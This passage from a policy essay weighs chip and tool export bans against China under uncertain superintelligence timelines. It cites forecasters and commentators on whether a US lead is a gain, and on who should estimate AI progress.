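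Basing policy on the probability of each arrival date is difficult because forecasts change quickly. The AI Futures Project's dates moved by years within a few months, and a government that recalculated its chip policy after each forecast would have reversed itself even more often than Washington has. Mowshowitz's simpler standard is that a plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027, or if it has no fallback when superintelligence doesn't arrive then. A tool ban alone fails the first test, but a tool ban and a chip ban together pass both, provided that policymakers have decided in advance what evidence would lead them to ease the chip ban.

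A deeper objection is that G may not be a gain, because the test assumes that the United States is better off if it gets powerful AI with a lead over China. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe, and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous for everyone. If they are right, a lead is worth having only if American companies use it to slow down. Ziegler worries that the controls make a joint pause less likely, which would also lower G. G could therefore be small or negative however short the timeline.

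The government may also be the wrong party to estimate the dates. Segal points out that the companies building the newest models hold most of the knowledge about what those models can do. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress, but the best evidence on it in 2026 came from METR, whose access depended on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic's fear of helping competitors is a much stronger reason to withhold the redacted parts from the public than from the officials who decide which chips China may buy.
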